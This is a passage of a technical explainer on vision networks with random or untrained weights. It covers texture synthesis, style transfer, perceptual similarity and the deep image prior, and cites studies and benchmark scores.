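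Such restrictions can determine an entire pattern up to rotation. For example, in the ring of 12 black and white pixels 000111000111, six sequences of four neighboring pixels occur twice each: 0001, 0011, 0111, 1110, 1100 and 1000. Any ring with these counts must also consist of runs of three, because a single 1 would need the sequence 010, a pair would need 0110, and a run of four or more would need 1111, none of which occurs. The same reasoning applies to the zeros, so the ring must be the original, possibly rotated. The argument also works for a ring of 1,200 pixels with this repeating pattern, even though each sequence covers only four pixels.

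Narrower measurements allow more patterns. For example, the ring 001100001111 has exactly the same counts of three-pixel sequences as the original, but its runs are uneven. This may be why the multi-scale network, with filters up to 55 pixels wide, did better on brick walls. The comparison is loose because a Gram matrix stores average products, not complete counts.

### Does the method copy the original?

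The four-pixel counts worked perfectly on the ring because only the original pattern matched them. A texture model should allow many different images, so a method that can produce only the original photograph has just copied it.

A 256×256 color image consists of 196,608 numbers, fewer than the 524,800 statistics of the multi-scale network. With 3,267 feature maps, the Gram matrix has about 5.3 million distinct entries. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues acknowledge that the original may be the only image of its size that matches all the statistics exactly. They report less variety than with VGG, though three samples that started from different noise still looked clearly different. They argue that a texture should include every image whose mismatch is small, not only those that match exactly. The output then depends on when the optimizer stops as well as on the statistics.

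Mongia, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *On Random Weights for Texture Generation in One Layer CNNs*, worked out which images match exactly in a simplified case. They removed the ReLU and let the filters wrap around the edges of the image. Each Gram entry is then a weighted sum of the image's powers:

G<sub>ij</sub> = Σ F<sub>i</sub>(ω)* · F<sub>j</sub>(ω) · |X(ω)|²

Here F<sub>i</sub>(ω) is the Fourier transform of filter i, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and |X(ω)|² is the image's power at frequency ω. When i = j, this is the formula Saxe and colleagues derived for a pooling unit with squared responses. The formula does not include the phases of the waves, so infinitely many images always match. With enough filters, the matching images are exactly those with the original's power spectrum, whether the filters are random or trained. Most of them are noise without edges, like Simoncelli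 and Olshausen's example.

The formula also shows that a Gram matrix constrains an image less than its number of entries suggests. Two 11×11 filters at the same position cover pixels at most 10 apart in each direction, so without the ReLU, every entry for a grayscale image is determined by the average products of pixels at 221 different separations. A thousand filters give about half a million distinct entries, but these contain no more information than those 221 averages.

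With a ReLU, the statistics can distinguish signals that have the same power spectrum. For example, the pixel rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, −½) have the same power spectrum, and the squares of each add up to 1. (Pixel values can be negative because the network first subtracts the average brightness.) After a ReLU, the sum of squares is still 1 for the first row but ¾ for the second. Mongia and colleagues proved that, for almost any one-dimensional signal, adding random filters makes it increasingly likely that only the signal's shifted copies have exactly the same Gram matrix.

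The proof relies on finding filters whose response to the signal is positive at just one position. After the ReLU, each of these filters has a single nonzero value, and the Gram matrix gives its square. If the Gram matrix entry for two such filters is nonzero, they respond at the same position. With enough of these filters, one can write as many linear equations as the signal has values and solve for the signal.

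Filters whose response is positive at exactly one position are extremely rare. If the signs of the responses were independent coin flips, only about one filter in 52,000 would have this property for 20 positions, and an image has tens of thousands of positions. The theorem also uses filters as long as the signal. It shows that copying happens in the limit, but not that 1,024 small filters come close to that limit.

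### Varying the number of statistics

Brochard and colleagues tested the trade-off directly with a wavelet model of adjustable size. The model has the same form as the random-filter network, with a ReLU after each filter and average products between the results, but its filters are Morlet wavelets at five sizes, four angles and four phases. It also multiplies responses at positions some distance apart, which helps with long-range patterns. The group synthesized gray-scale images of 256×256 pixels, or 65,536 numbers, with three versions:

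| Version | Approximate number of statistics | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3,900 | Shapes and outlines less accurate |
| Intermediate | 39,000 | Most shapes preserved, little copying |
| Large | 157,000 | Visible copies of patches from the original |

Copying became conspicuous in the version that had more statistics than the image had pixels, as the objection implies. Large wavelets also caused copying, because they cover so much of the image that few independent positions remain to average over. In the color model, adding a sixth, larger wavelet size made the program reproduce one photograph almost exactly, while using only four sizes lost the photograph's larger bubbles.

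On some black-and-white pictures that were not uniform textures, only the model of Portilla and Simoncelli reproduced the original, although it used far fewer statistics than the others. When Brochard and colleagues removed its products between responses at different positions, it sometimes failed to do so. VGG and the random network also copied some patches of non-uniform images.

Brochard and colleagues' intermediate version matched the visual quality of VGG and of random filters on gray-scale textures, using roughly a fifteenth as many statistics as the random network. None of the models produced whole flowers from a photograph of flowers.

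### Random filters against designed and trained ones

A more recent comparison comes from DuTell, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *GramStatTexNet*. Their model computes a Gram matrix from a fixed bank of wave-shaped filters at several sizes, angles and phases, without any training. On 11 textures of 256×256 pixels, they scored it against the earlier methods:

| Model | Filters | Statistics | DISTS (lower is better) | DreamSim (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
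|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portilla and Simoncelli | Wavelets | about 8,400 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| DuTell and colleagues | Wave-shaped, fixed | 28,929 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues | Random, eight sizes | 524,800 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gatys and colleagues | VGG, trained | about 852,000 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

DISTS and DreamSim use features of trained networks to estimate how similar two pictures look to a person. DISTS uses VGG, which favors the method of Gatys and colleagues. SSIM compares small windows at the same place in two images, and an exact copy scores 1. The random filters scored 0.15, so they did not simply reproduce the photographs in place, but SSIM cannot rule out shifted copies, which would also score low. Random filters came first or tied for first on seven of the nine scores that DuTell and colleagues used.

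The random network needed 18 times as many statistics as the designed filters for a modest gain in quality. Trained filters can also work with far fewer statistics than the full set. Gatys and colleagues cut their model from 852,000 statistics to 177,000 by using one layer at each scale, and then to about 10,000 by keeping only the 64 main combinations of feature maps in each layer, with little loss of quality. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, synthesized textures that looked similar to the originals from 1,475 VGG statistics. By their account, the random-filter result holds when the number of statistics is on the order of millions.

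Training therefore seems to make a texture model more compact, but careful design can provide much of the same benefit. DuTell and colleagues also trained a small network to find which of their 28,929 statistics best identify a texture. The top 5,000 gave acceptable results, but 5,000 chosen at random did better, and in some cases 1,000 random ones were enough.

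## Style transfer, image reconstruction and image similarity with random weights

Style transfer repaints a photograph in the manner of a painting. Gatys and colleagues, who developed the method with a trained VGG, adjust the pixels of an image x to minimize the sum of two terms:

α · L<sub>content</sub> + β · L<sub>style</sub>

The content term compares x with the photograph by summing the squared differences between their feature maps at each position in one layer. The style term compares x with the painting using the Gram matrices of several layers, as in texture synthesis. The coefficients α and β set the balance between the two terms.

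The style and content terms respond to different changes. In the earlier Gram matrix example, shuffling the positions in both feature maps in the same way turned (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) into (2, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). The Gram matrix stayed the same, so the style term is zero. But each of the eight responses changed by 1, so the squared differences in the content term add up to 8.

He, Wang and Hopcroft replaced VGG's trained weights with random ones in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*. Besides synthesizing textures, they transferred the styles of Van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and several Chinese painters to photographs. They judged by eye that the results were comparable to those of the trained network, which drew slightly smoother lines.

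### Rebuilding a photograph from random features

Using the content term alone tests how much information a layer keeps, much like the test Jarrett and colleagues ran on their feature maps. The program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the layer's responses match those of a photograph.

He, Wang and Hopcroft made good reconstructions of a photograph of a monkey from each of the 16 convolutional and 5 pooling layers of their random VGG. They could recover rough contours even from the first two fully connected layers. With trained weights, they could rarely recover even the contours from the fifth pooling layer. For a late convolutional layer, the random network produced a better reconstruction after 100 steps than the trained network did after 2,000.

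As in the texture experiments, they chose each layer's weights from several random sets, using the monkey photograph to decide.

This selection uses one image and no labels, so the weights have not learned from a dataset. It also adds very little information. Keeping the best of eight sets, for example, amounts to three yes-or-no choices per layer, or 48 over 16 layers that contain about 20 million weights. But because these weights were selected for working well, their success does not show that an ordinary random draw would work. For reconstruction, the paper also reports results for a VGG with purely random weights, which had lower errors than the trained network too. Selection mainly made the results more consistent.

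### Why random features keep the information

The number of responses in the first layer partly explains why an image can be reconstructed from a network with random weights. A 227×227 color image contains 154,587 numbers, and the 64 feature maps of VGG's first layer contain about 3.3 million, or 21 for every number in the image. With random weights, the ReLU sets roughly half of these responses to zero. Each remaining response is a known weighted sum of pixel values, so there are about ten linear equations for every unknown.

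Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017) developed a theory for one layer in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They assume that an image is a sum of a few patterns shaped like the layer's filters, and that the layer keeps both positive and negative responses. To rebuild the image, they add up copies of the filters, each multiplied by its response. The reconstruction is perfect if the filters are perpendicular to one another and there are enough of them, because no pattern then affects another's response.

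Random filters are nearly perpendicular when they have many weights. The cosine of the angle between two random filters is typically about 1/√n, where n is the number of weights in each. This is 0.19 for filters in VGG's first layer, which have 27 weights, and 0.015 for filters that take 512 feature maps as input, which have 4,608.

The theory measures the remaining interference with a number δ, the largest proportion by which the filters can distort the squared length of a signal made from a few patterns. If the same δ holds for sums of two such signals, the error of the rebuilt image, relative to the image, is at most

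5δ/(1 − δ) · √((1 + δ)/(1 − δ))

A δ of 0.01 limits the error to about 5%, but a δ of 0.1 allows 61%. The bound is therefore useful only when the filters are nearly perpendicular. Gilbert and colleagues left the extension to several layers for later work.

He, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, tested deeper layers by training decoder networks to turn feature maps back into images. They trained decoders on ImageNet for both random and trained versions of VGG. Decoders for the random features learned faster and made smaller errors. Errors rose steeply with depth for the trained network but slowly for the random one. The random and trained versions of AlexNet differed little.

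The last group of convolutional layers produces 115,200 numbers, fewer than the image contains, but the decoder still rebuilt recognizable pictures from features computed with random weights. Some of the detail may come from the decoder, which had learned what photographs look like. But the decoder for the trained features had the same advantage, so the comparison suggests that training removes information. He and colleagues propose that a network trained to classify discards whatever does not help to tell categories apart, such as the background behind a dog.

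They also left the decoder random, so no part of the system was trained. Shapes remained visible in reconstructions from the first three groups of layers, though the colors were lost, and the images improved as the number of feature maps grew from 4 to 2,048. Much of this is probably because each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around the same location.

### VGG and residual networks

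All the style transfer results above come from VGG. In *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer*, Wang, Li and Vasconcelos (2021) compared VGG with ResNet-50, a better classifier. They drew the random weights once, without selection. With random weights, VGG still transferred style but ResNet did not. Even with trained weights, ResNet transferred mainly colors and gave noisier images than VGG.

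To find the cause, they changed one part of the architecture at a time, including filter size, depth and pooling. Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, accounted for most of the difference. Removing them from a random ResNet brought its results close to those of a random VGG, and adding them to a VGG-like network made its results much worse.

The explanation lies in how a residual block computes its output:

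output = ReLU(correction + input)

The input to a residual block has already passed through a ReLU, so it is never negative. Adding a positive correction makes a large response larger, and only a large negative correction can cancel it. In the deeper layers of the random ResNet, a few responses became very large and the rest stayed small.

Large responses distort the style term because it squares the differences between Gram entries. Suppose one entry is 100 and another is 1. A 5% error in the large entry adds 25 to the loss, while missing the small one entirely adds 1. The program therefore concentrates on a few dominant patterns of the painting and neglects the others.

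Wang and colleagues evened out the responses with a softmax, a function that turns all the responses of a layer into positive numbers that add up to 1. They applied it only when computing the two terms and left the network itself unchanged. In an online study, participants chose which of two images looked more like the painting:

| Choice | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with softmax over ResNet-50 without | 83.0% | 84.3% |
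| Inception-v3 with softmax over Inception-v3 without | 65.3% | 89.3% |
| Wide ResNet with softmax over Wide ResNet without | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| VGG with softmax over VGG without | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-50 with softmax over VGG without | 66.7% | 76.7% |

The softmax helped every network with shortcut connections and made little difference to VGG. Multiplying the responses by a constant below 0.1 also worked, so numerical scale may have been part of the problem, as it probably was when random VGG failed to produce textures.

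Wang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than learned weights for style transfer. Their study participants never compared a random network with a trained one, so this conclusion rests on example images. The experiments on residual connections are stronger evidence because they changed the architecture and kept the weights random. They also show that a good architecture for one task can be poor for another. For example, moving the shortcut so that it adds both positive and negative values would reduce the buildup of activations, but one such design cut ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 62%.

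### Agreement with human judgments of similarity

Feature maps can also be used to measure how similar two images look. Pixel distance measures this poorly, since blurring an image greatly changes how it looks but adds little squared error. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgments to find out which measures match human perception. In the main test, participants saw a 64×64 patch and two altered versions, and chose the version closer to the original.

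The network measure rescales the responses at each position in the feature maps of several layers to length one. It then adds up the squared differences between the two images' rescaled responses, averaged over positions. A measure's score is the share of human choices it matches. If four of five people pick the left version, a measure that also picks it scores 80% on that example. A person scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average, because people sometimes side with the minority.

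| Measure | Artificial distortions | Outputs of image-processing programs | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| Random network | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| Network with k-means filters | 74.8% | 62.5% | 66.6% |
| Trained VGG | 75.7% | 62.6% | 67.0% |
| Trained AlexNet | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| People | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

Guessing would score 50%. The random network improved on pixel distance by 1.1 points, compared with 5.7 for trained AlexNet. Zhang and colleagues concluded that architecture alone does not explain the networks' agreement with human judgments. The k-means filters, which need no labels, gained 3.4 points.

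In *Understanding and Simplifying Perceptual Distances*, Amir and Weiss (2021) found that random networks do much better after two changes. They combined the votes of 20 random VGGs on each choice, which reduces the effect of an unlucky draw, and they shifted the weights of every first-layer filter to average zero for each color. For example, the random filter (0.3, −1.1) becomes (0.7, −0.7). Brightening both pixels by 0.1 changes the original filter's response by −0.08 but doesn't change the new one's. On the artificial distortions, the combined vote scored close to trained VGG. The comparison somewhat favors the random networks, since it used only one trained network.

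Amir and Weiss also worked out what such a measure computes. They analyzed a network with one layer of 3×3 filters, several 1×1 layers and average pooling over 32×32 windows. As the number of random filters grows without limit, the distance between two images becomes a comparison between the collections of small patches in each window:

distance = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 · (average similarity between A and B)

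Suppose window A contains the patches p and q, each patch has similarity 1 to itself, and p and q have similarity 0.2. If window B contains the same patches in swapped places, the average similarities within A, within B and between the two windows are all 0.6, so the distance is 0. If B contains p twice, the distance is 0.6 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.4. The measure depends on which patches a window contains, not on where they are. Calculating this distance directly, without any network, agreed with human judgments about as well as trained VGG did.

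The same property helps when a program must produce one image that is close to many possible answers. Amir and Weiss looked for the best single match to 50 slightly shifted crops of a photograph. Pixel distance gave a blurred average, while random VGG gave an image about as sharp as trained VGG. Random VGG needed new weights at every step and rescaled responses to do this. The results from random and trained networks differed more noticeably on sets of faces of different people. Using trained filters in only the first layer, with random weights above them, removed most of the difference.

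### Recent results

Other researchers now use random filters to train restoration networks. *RaFL* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a network's output with the clean image through random convolutions, waves and wavelets. On smartphone photographs, this gave an average PSNR of 40.28 decibels over eight runs, compared with 39.64 for a plain pixel comparison. Keeping the same filters throughout training gave only 39.67. Any fixed set responds weakly to some kinds of error, and redrawing the filters probably helps by changing which errors those are.

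The main benefit of the new filters was consistency. Their results varied between runs by 0.13 decibels, compared with 1.00 for pixel comparison, though the two methods also used different optimizers. The two methods scored almost the same on LPIPS, a measure Zhang and colleagues developed from trained networks.

Trained features do not always match human judgments either. Long, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI?*, applied distances from trained networks to data graphics. Some of these distances matched human groupings of scatterplots better than traditional measures tuned on the same plots. For individual marks, they worked well for differences in size but poorly for color and shape.

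Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, studied similarity between whole objects. From each network's responses to 22,248 photographs, they extracted 50 dimensions, such as how strongly a picture resembles animals or food, and scored each dimension by how consistently it recurs across 162 vision models. Untrained networks scored near the bottom, as did raw pixels and random noise, so architecture alone does not seem to produce the dimensions that trained networks share. Models with more of these shared dimensions also better predicted which objects people judge to be alike.

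## The deep image prior

The style transfer and reconstruction experiments kept a random network's weights fixed and adjusted the pixels of an image. The deep image prior instead adjusts the weights so that the network's output fits a single damaged photograph, and stops before the output reproduces the damage too.

### Fitting a network to one image

The network is a generator, which turns a block of numbers z into an image x. With θ standing for all its weights, x = f<sub>θ</sub>(z). Ulyanov and colleagues restore a noisy photograph in these steps:

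1. Fill z with random numbers between 0 and 0.1. It has the same height and width as the photograph, and 32 channels.
2. Give the network random weights.
3. Run the network on z to get an image.
4. Measure how far this image is from the damaged photograph.
5. Use backpropagation to calculate how each weight affects that distance, and change every weight slightly to reduce it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 about 1,800 times, keeping the same z, and take the network's output as the restored photograph.

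The network is shaped like an hourglass. Its first part halves the width and height of the feature maps five times, so for a 512×512 image they shrink to 16×16. The second part enlarges them by bilinear upsampling. Skip connections carry four feature maps at each size directly from the first part to the second. The network has about two million weights, while a 512×512 color image has only 786,432 numbers, so the network could in principle reproduce any image, including one full of noise.

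In symbols, the method is

θ* = argmin<sub>θ</sub> E(f<sub>θ</sub>(z); x₀), x* = f<sub>θ*</sub>(z)

where x₀ is the damaged image, x* is the restored one, and argmin means the weights that make E smallest. In practice the program often stops before it reaches the minimum. Only E changes from one kind of damage to another:

- Denoising: E = ‖x − x₀‖²
- Super-resolution, which enlarges a small image: E = ‖d(x) − x₀‖², where d shrinks x to the size of x₀
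- Inpainting, which fills in missing pixels: E = ‖(x − x₀) ⊙ m‖², where the mask m is 1 at known pixels and 0 at missing ones, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel

The inpainting loss doesn't depend on the missing pixels, so a program that adjusted pixels directly would leave them at their starting values. A network fills them in because its output pixels share weights. Suppose a tiny network has one filter with two weights, (a, b), and the fixed input is 1, 2, 1, 3. Its three outputs are a + 2b, 2a + b and a + 3b. If the first two pixels of the picture are 8 and 7 and the third is missing, the weights must be a = 2 and b = 3, and the third output is 11. The real network has so many weights that the known pixels don't determine them, so the fill is not unique. Ulyanov and colleagues show that different inputs z give different fills for the same holes.

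### Photographs are faster to fit than noise

To find out why a network that can reproduce any image still works as an image prior, Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the network to four targets and recorded the loss at each step: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the same photograph with its pixels in random order, and pure noise. The loss fell quickly for both versions of the intact photograph and much more slowly for the shuffled pixels and the pure noise, although the network could eventually fit noise too.

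The shuffled photograph is the most informative target. It contains exactly the same pixel values as the original, so the difference in speed must come from how the pixels are arranged. The prior therefore lies in the order in which the fitting reaches different images. (The reasons for that order, including the low-frequency bias of these networks, need a separate discussion.)

The difference in speed makes denoising possible, provided that the fitting stops in time. With noise of standard deviation 25, the mean squared error between the clean and noisy photographs is about 625, so an output with a lower error against the noisy photograph must contain some of the noise. In super-resolution, if the small image is free of noise, the clean large image has a loss of zero, so stopping in time matters less. The network can still produce a wrong image that also has zero loss.

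In one photograph, heavy JPEG compression had left square blocks and halos. After 2,400 steps of fitting the network to it, the network had recovered most of the picture without these artifacts, but after 50,000 steps it had reproduced them. The program used the plain denoising loss and had no description of JPEG compression.

### Restoration scores

The standard denoising test uses nine color images with noise of standard deviation 25. CBM3D and non-local means, the two comparison methods, also need no training. They look for similar patches within the noisy image and combine them.

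| Method | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Deep image prior, 1,800 steps | 29.22 dB |
| Non-local means | 30.26 dB |
| Deep image prior, averaging the outputs of the last steps | 30.43 dB |
| Deep image prior, averaging over two runs as well | 31.00 dB |
| CBM3D | 31.42 dB |

Without averaging, the deep image prior scored lower than both competitors. Averaging its outputs across steps and runs cut its mean squared error by about a third, probably because the errors vary and partly cancel. It still scored slightly lower than CBM3D, a method from 2007.

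It did much better on a benchmark of real camera noise, where Ulyanov and colleagues report 41.95 dB, compared with 30.13 dB for CBM3D. The architecture mattered almost as much as the choice of method. The score fell to 35.05 dB with a standard U-Net, an hourglass with much wider skip connections, and to 31.95 dB with a ResNet.

For super-resolution, the supplement lists scores for each image in two small test sets, Set5 and Set14. The averages for enlargement by a factor of 4 are:

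| Method | Training images | Set5 | Set14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the pixels directly | None | 26.56 dB | 24.93 dB |
| Bicubic interpolation | None | 28.43 dB | 26.05 dB |
| Total variation penalty | None | 28.86 dB | 26.42 dB |
| Deep image prior | None | 29.90 dB | 27.00 dB |
| SRResNet | Large dataset | 32.10 dB | 28.53 dB |

The control in the top row minimizes the same loss as the deep image prior but without a network, so the deep image prior's 3.3 dB gain over it on Set5 comes from generating the image with a network and from the way the fitting proceeds. The deep image prior beat bicubic interpolation, a standard method of enlarging pictures, by 4.1 dB on a picture of a butterfly, but scored 0.3 dB lower on pictures of a baby and a head. SRResNet, a trained network, scored 2.2 dB higher than the deep image prior on Set5.

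To test inpainting, Ulyanov and colleagues removed half the pixels of 11 images at random. On all 11 images, the deep image prior beat a method that builds a dictionary of patterns from the damaged image, by 2.3 dB on average. It could also fill large holes by extending the surrounding texture, but they did not expect it to work where filling the hole requires knowing what the object is, as with a missing part of a face.

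The quality of the filling depended most on architecture when the holes were large. Deeper networks filled them much better, while skip connections made the results much worse. The supplement attributes the harm from skip connections to short paths from input to output, which let the network memorize single pixels without forming regular patterns. In another test, several architectures reconstructed an image from only 2% of its pixels. All of them matched the known pixels closely but produced different pictures, so the architecture largely determined the rest of the image.

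### What "no learning" covers

Only the damaged image shapes the weights, but the settings around them are a different matter. Ulyanov and colleagues give these for their main experiments:

| Task | Steps | Learning rate | Changes to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 1,800 | 0.01 | None |
| Super-resolution, 4× | 2,000 | 0.01 | None |
| Super-resolution, 8× | 4,000 | 0.01 | None |
| Removing text | 6,000 | 0.01 | None |
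| Half the pixels missing | 11,000 | 0.001 | None |
| Large holes | 5,000 | 0.01 or 0.1 | No skip connections |

The learning rate sets how much the weights change at each step. In one of the large-hole experiments, the input was a pair of smooth ramps giving each pixel's coordinates. Using these ramps instead of random noise favors smooth output even more.

People chose such settings by comparing results, so some of their knowledge about photographs enters the method. For instance, the supplement reports that transposed convolutions gave worse images than fixed upsampling, and that the ramps helped with large holes but not with other tasks. The amount of knowledge added this way is small, since there are only a few dozen settings compared with two million weights, and the supplement reports that a wide range of settings gave acceptable results.

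Meyer, Wissel and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Parameter Selection in Deep Image Prior for Fluorescence Microscopy Image Denoising*, measured how much the settings matter on a different kind of picture. For 165 microscope images with a nearly noise-free reference, they tried 70 hourglass networks of different depths and widths, with and without skip connections, and 30 stopping points for each. The search took 33 days. On the 55 images they held back for checking, the average scores were:

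| Settings | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Original settings of Ulyanov and colleagues | 31.90 dB |
| One setting for all images, chosen on the other 110 | 33.72 dB |
| One setting for each combination of microscope and specimen | 34.99 dB |
| Best setting for each image, chosen with the clean reference | 35.56 dB |

The best number of steps was often 300 to 500 for one type of microscope and as high as 2,900 for others. Images with much fine detail tended to need shallower, wider networks. Skip connections helped in almost every case, although they had earlier ruined attempts to fill large holes.

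The 3.1 dB gain between the top and third rows comes from choosing settings using 110 other images that have clean references. This is a small form of learning from a dataset, even though every fit still starts from random weights. Anyone who claims that a deep image prior uses no training data therefore needs to state where its settings came from.

### Deciding when to stop

The number of steps is the hardest setting to fix in advance. In *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025) fitted the same network, from the same random start, to four noisy photographs of cats, and the best step to stop at was different for each. Without a clean original, a user can't measure the PSNR to find its peak.

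One popular stopping rule uses the variance of the last W outputs, which is their average squared distance from their mean. The variance is large at first, while the main shapes are forming. It falls as the picture settles and rises again when noise starts to appear, so the rule picks the step where it is lowest. But the output can fluctuate for other reasons, such as fine texture, and the variance may reach its minimum long before the best step.

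Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, start from an ideal case in which a second photograph of the same scene exists, with its own independent noise. The network is fitted to only one of the two. Its output knows nothing of the noise in the other, so on average

error against the second photograph = error against the clean image + σ²

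where σ² is the variance of the noise. Suppose σ is 25 and the true errors after 1,000, 1,800 and 3,000 steps are 90, 75 and 140. The errors against the second photograph are then about 715, 700 and 765. The added 625 is the same each time, so the lowest value still marks the best step. An image has so many pixels that a single extra photograph gives a reliable average.

Since a second photograph rarely exists, Huang and colleagues build a substitute from the damaged one in three ways:

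- For color images, they find the two color channels that are most alike and compare the network's output in one channel with the noisy version of the other.
- For gray-scale images, they leave about 2% of the pixels out of the loss and check the output against those.
- For more difficult noise, they train the network to produce an extra copy of the image with added noise, and compare this copy with another one that has different added noise. They stop when the difference between the two contains the highest frequencies.

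These substitutes are imperfect because they share some noise with the image being fitted, and the rule treats shared noise as part of the picture. They still worked well on color images. On Urban100, a set of city photographs, with strong Gaussian noise, the color-channel rule stopped an average of only 0.18 dB below the best step, compared with 2.75 dB for the variance rule. Leaving out pixels was less reliable. It did well with Gaussian noise, but on one set of MRI scans with Poisson noise, whose strength depends on brightness, it lost 4.49 dB, compared with 2.93 dB for the variance rule. Rules of this kind also can't do better than the best step, which scored only 21.6 dB on the noisy city photographs.

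### Tomography

The same method works when the data are not a picture. A computed tomography (CT) scanner records how much X-ray passes through an object from many angles, and a program calculates the image from these measurements. The loss becomes ‖A·f<sub>θ</sub>(z) − y‖², where y is the list of measurements and A is a matrix that converts an image into the measurements the scanner would record.

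Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*, tested it on a real scan of a walnut, using 60 angles and 128 detector pixels. That is 7,680 measurements for an image of 251,001 pixels, or one for every 33 unknowns. They compared the results with a reconstruction from a much more detailed scan:

| Method | Best step | Step chosen by the variance rule | After 10,000 steps |
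|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior | 28.58 dB | 26.10 dB | 17.55 dB |
| With a quick standard reconstruction as the input z | 28.61 dB | 28.04 dB | 17.61 dB |
| With a total variation penalty | 28.40 dB | 27.52 dB | 26.32 dB |
| "Self-guided" version | 28.83 dB | 26.11 dB | 28.82 dB |
| With a pretrained denoiser | 30.98 dB | 30.97 dB | 30.97 dB |

A total variation penalty without any network reached 26.88 dB. The plain deep image prior scored 1.7 dB higher at its best step but 0.8 dB lower at the step the variance rule selected. A user without the detailed scan would therefore have done better with the older total variation method.

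The methods in the other rows are meant to make the choice of stopping point less critical. The self-guided version adjusts the input z along with the weights, penalizes differences between the input and the output, and averages many outputs. It could run to the end with almost no loss of quality, and it used no other images. The pretrained denoiser gave the best result by far, but it had learned from a large collection of images. Arridge and colleagues tuned all the methods for the highest PSNR on this one walnut, so the small differences between the methods' results at their best steps mean little.

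### Against trained restorers

Trained networks still usually outperform untrained ones when they have suitable training data. Meyer and colleagues found that supervised networks scored about 2 to 3 dB higher than untrained ones on one fluorescence microscopy dataset and up to 5 dB higher on another, even after the search for better settings. However, supervised training needs pairs of noisy and clean images, and networks trained on one type of microscope image often do poorly on others.

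The results are closer in medical scanning. Alkhouri and colleagues report that the self-guided version outperformed MoDL, a supervised network, at reconstructing MRI scans from incomplete measurements. A related version that repeatedly feeds its output back in as input matched or beat diffusion models (networks trained to turn noise into images) on MRI and CT. Several of the review's authors developed these versions, and the review's side-by-side pictures come from the paper that introduced the second one, so comparisons by other groups would be stronger evidence.

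The deep image prior is also slow. A trained network restores an image in one pass, while the deep image prior fits a new network to each image, which took several minutes on a graphics processor in the original experiments. Starting from weights trained on a similar task can shorten the fitting. Arridge and colleagues trained the network on synthetic pictures of ellipses before fitting it to the walnut. The pretrained network started at about 24 dB instead of 6 and was less prone to fitting noise, though its peak was about 0.6 dB lower. Such a network is no longer untrained, since its starting weights come from a dataset.

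## What causes the deep image prior

Ulyanov and colleagues credited their restored photographs to the structure of the convolutional network, which includes learned 3×3 filters, fixed bilinear upsampling, a certain depth and width, and an input of random numbers. The result also depends on Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and on the step at which the fitting stops. Other researchers have since removed or replaced these parts one at a time and found that the learned filters were among the easiest to do without.

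### Low frequencies first

In *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, Chakrabarty and Maji (2019) tested which parts of a signal appear first in the network's output. Their simplest signal was a row of numbers that summed two equally strong waves, one with 5 cycles and one with 50. They fitted a network with ten convolutional layers to it and tracked each wave's strength in the output. The 5-cycle wave reached its correct strength after 45 steps and the 50-cycle wave after 151. When they replaced the convolutional layers with fully connected ones, both waves appeared at the same rate, whatever the network's depth or width.

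This low-frequency bias explains denoising, because low frequencies hold most of a photograph's power but only a small share of the noise. It also predicts that denoising will fail when the noise varies slowly and the picture has fine texture. Chakrabarty and Maji added slowly varying noise to two finely textured pictures. After 20 steps the network had reproduced the noise but not the texture, after 500 steps it had reproduced both, and no stopping point gave the clean picture.

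They then denoised nine small photographs with four networks and recorded the best score during each fit. The usual convolutional network reached 27.47 dB, while two versions with fully connected layers reached only 20.54 and 19.17 dB. The fourth network, which has no convolution or upsampling, reached 27.58 dB. It maps the coordinates of a pixel to that pixel's color through ten fully connected layers. Its colors change smoothly with position, and it started to reproduce the noise in one test picture only after about 50,000 steps, compared with 500 for the convolutional network. In these tests, the networks that denoised well were the ones with a low-frequency bias, whether or not they used convolution.

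### Why some patterns appear sooner

A simplified picture of the fitting explains where such a bias can come from. Changing one weight usually changes many output pixels at once, so a step that corrects one pixel also moves others. A table called the neural tangent kernel records, for every pair of pixels, how strongly they move together. For two neighboring pixels it might be

```
0.5  0.4
0.4  0.5
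```

Suppose the output starts at (0, 0) and the target is (10, 6). Each step multiplies the remaining error by this table and adds the result to the output. The first step gives 0.5×10 + 0.4×6 = 7.4 for the first pixel and 0.4×10 + 0.5×6 = 7.0 for the second. The output now has most of the target's brightness but hardly any of the difference between its pixels.

The reason is that the table has two special patterns, called eigenvectors, which it only rescales. It multiplies (1, 1), in which the pixels are equal, by 0.9, and (1, −1), in which they are opposite, by 0.1. These multipliers are the eigenvalues λ. A step removes a fraction λ of the remaining error in each pattern, so the fraction of the pattern that the output contains after t steps is

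1 − (1 − λ)<sup>t</sup>

| Steps | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 10 | about 1 | 0.096 |
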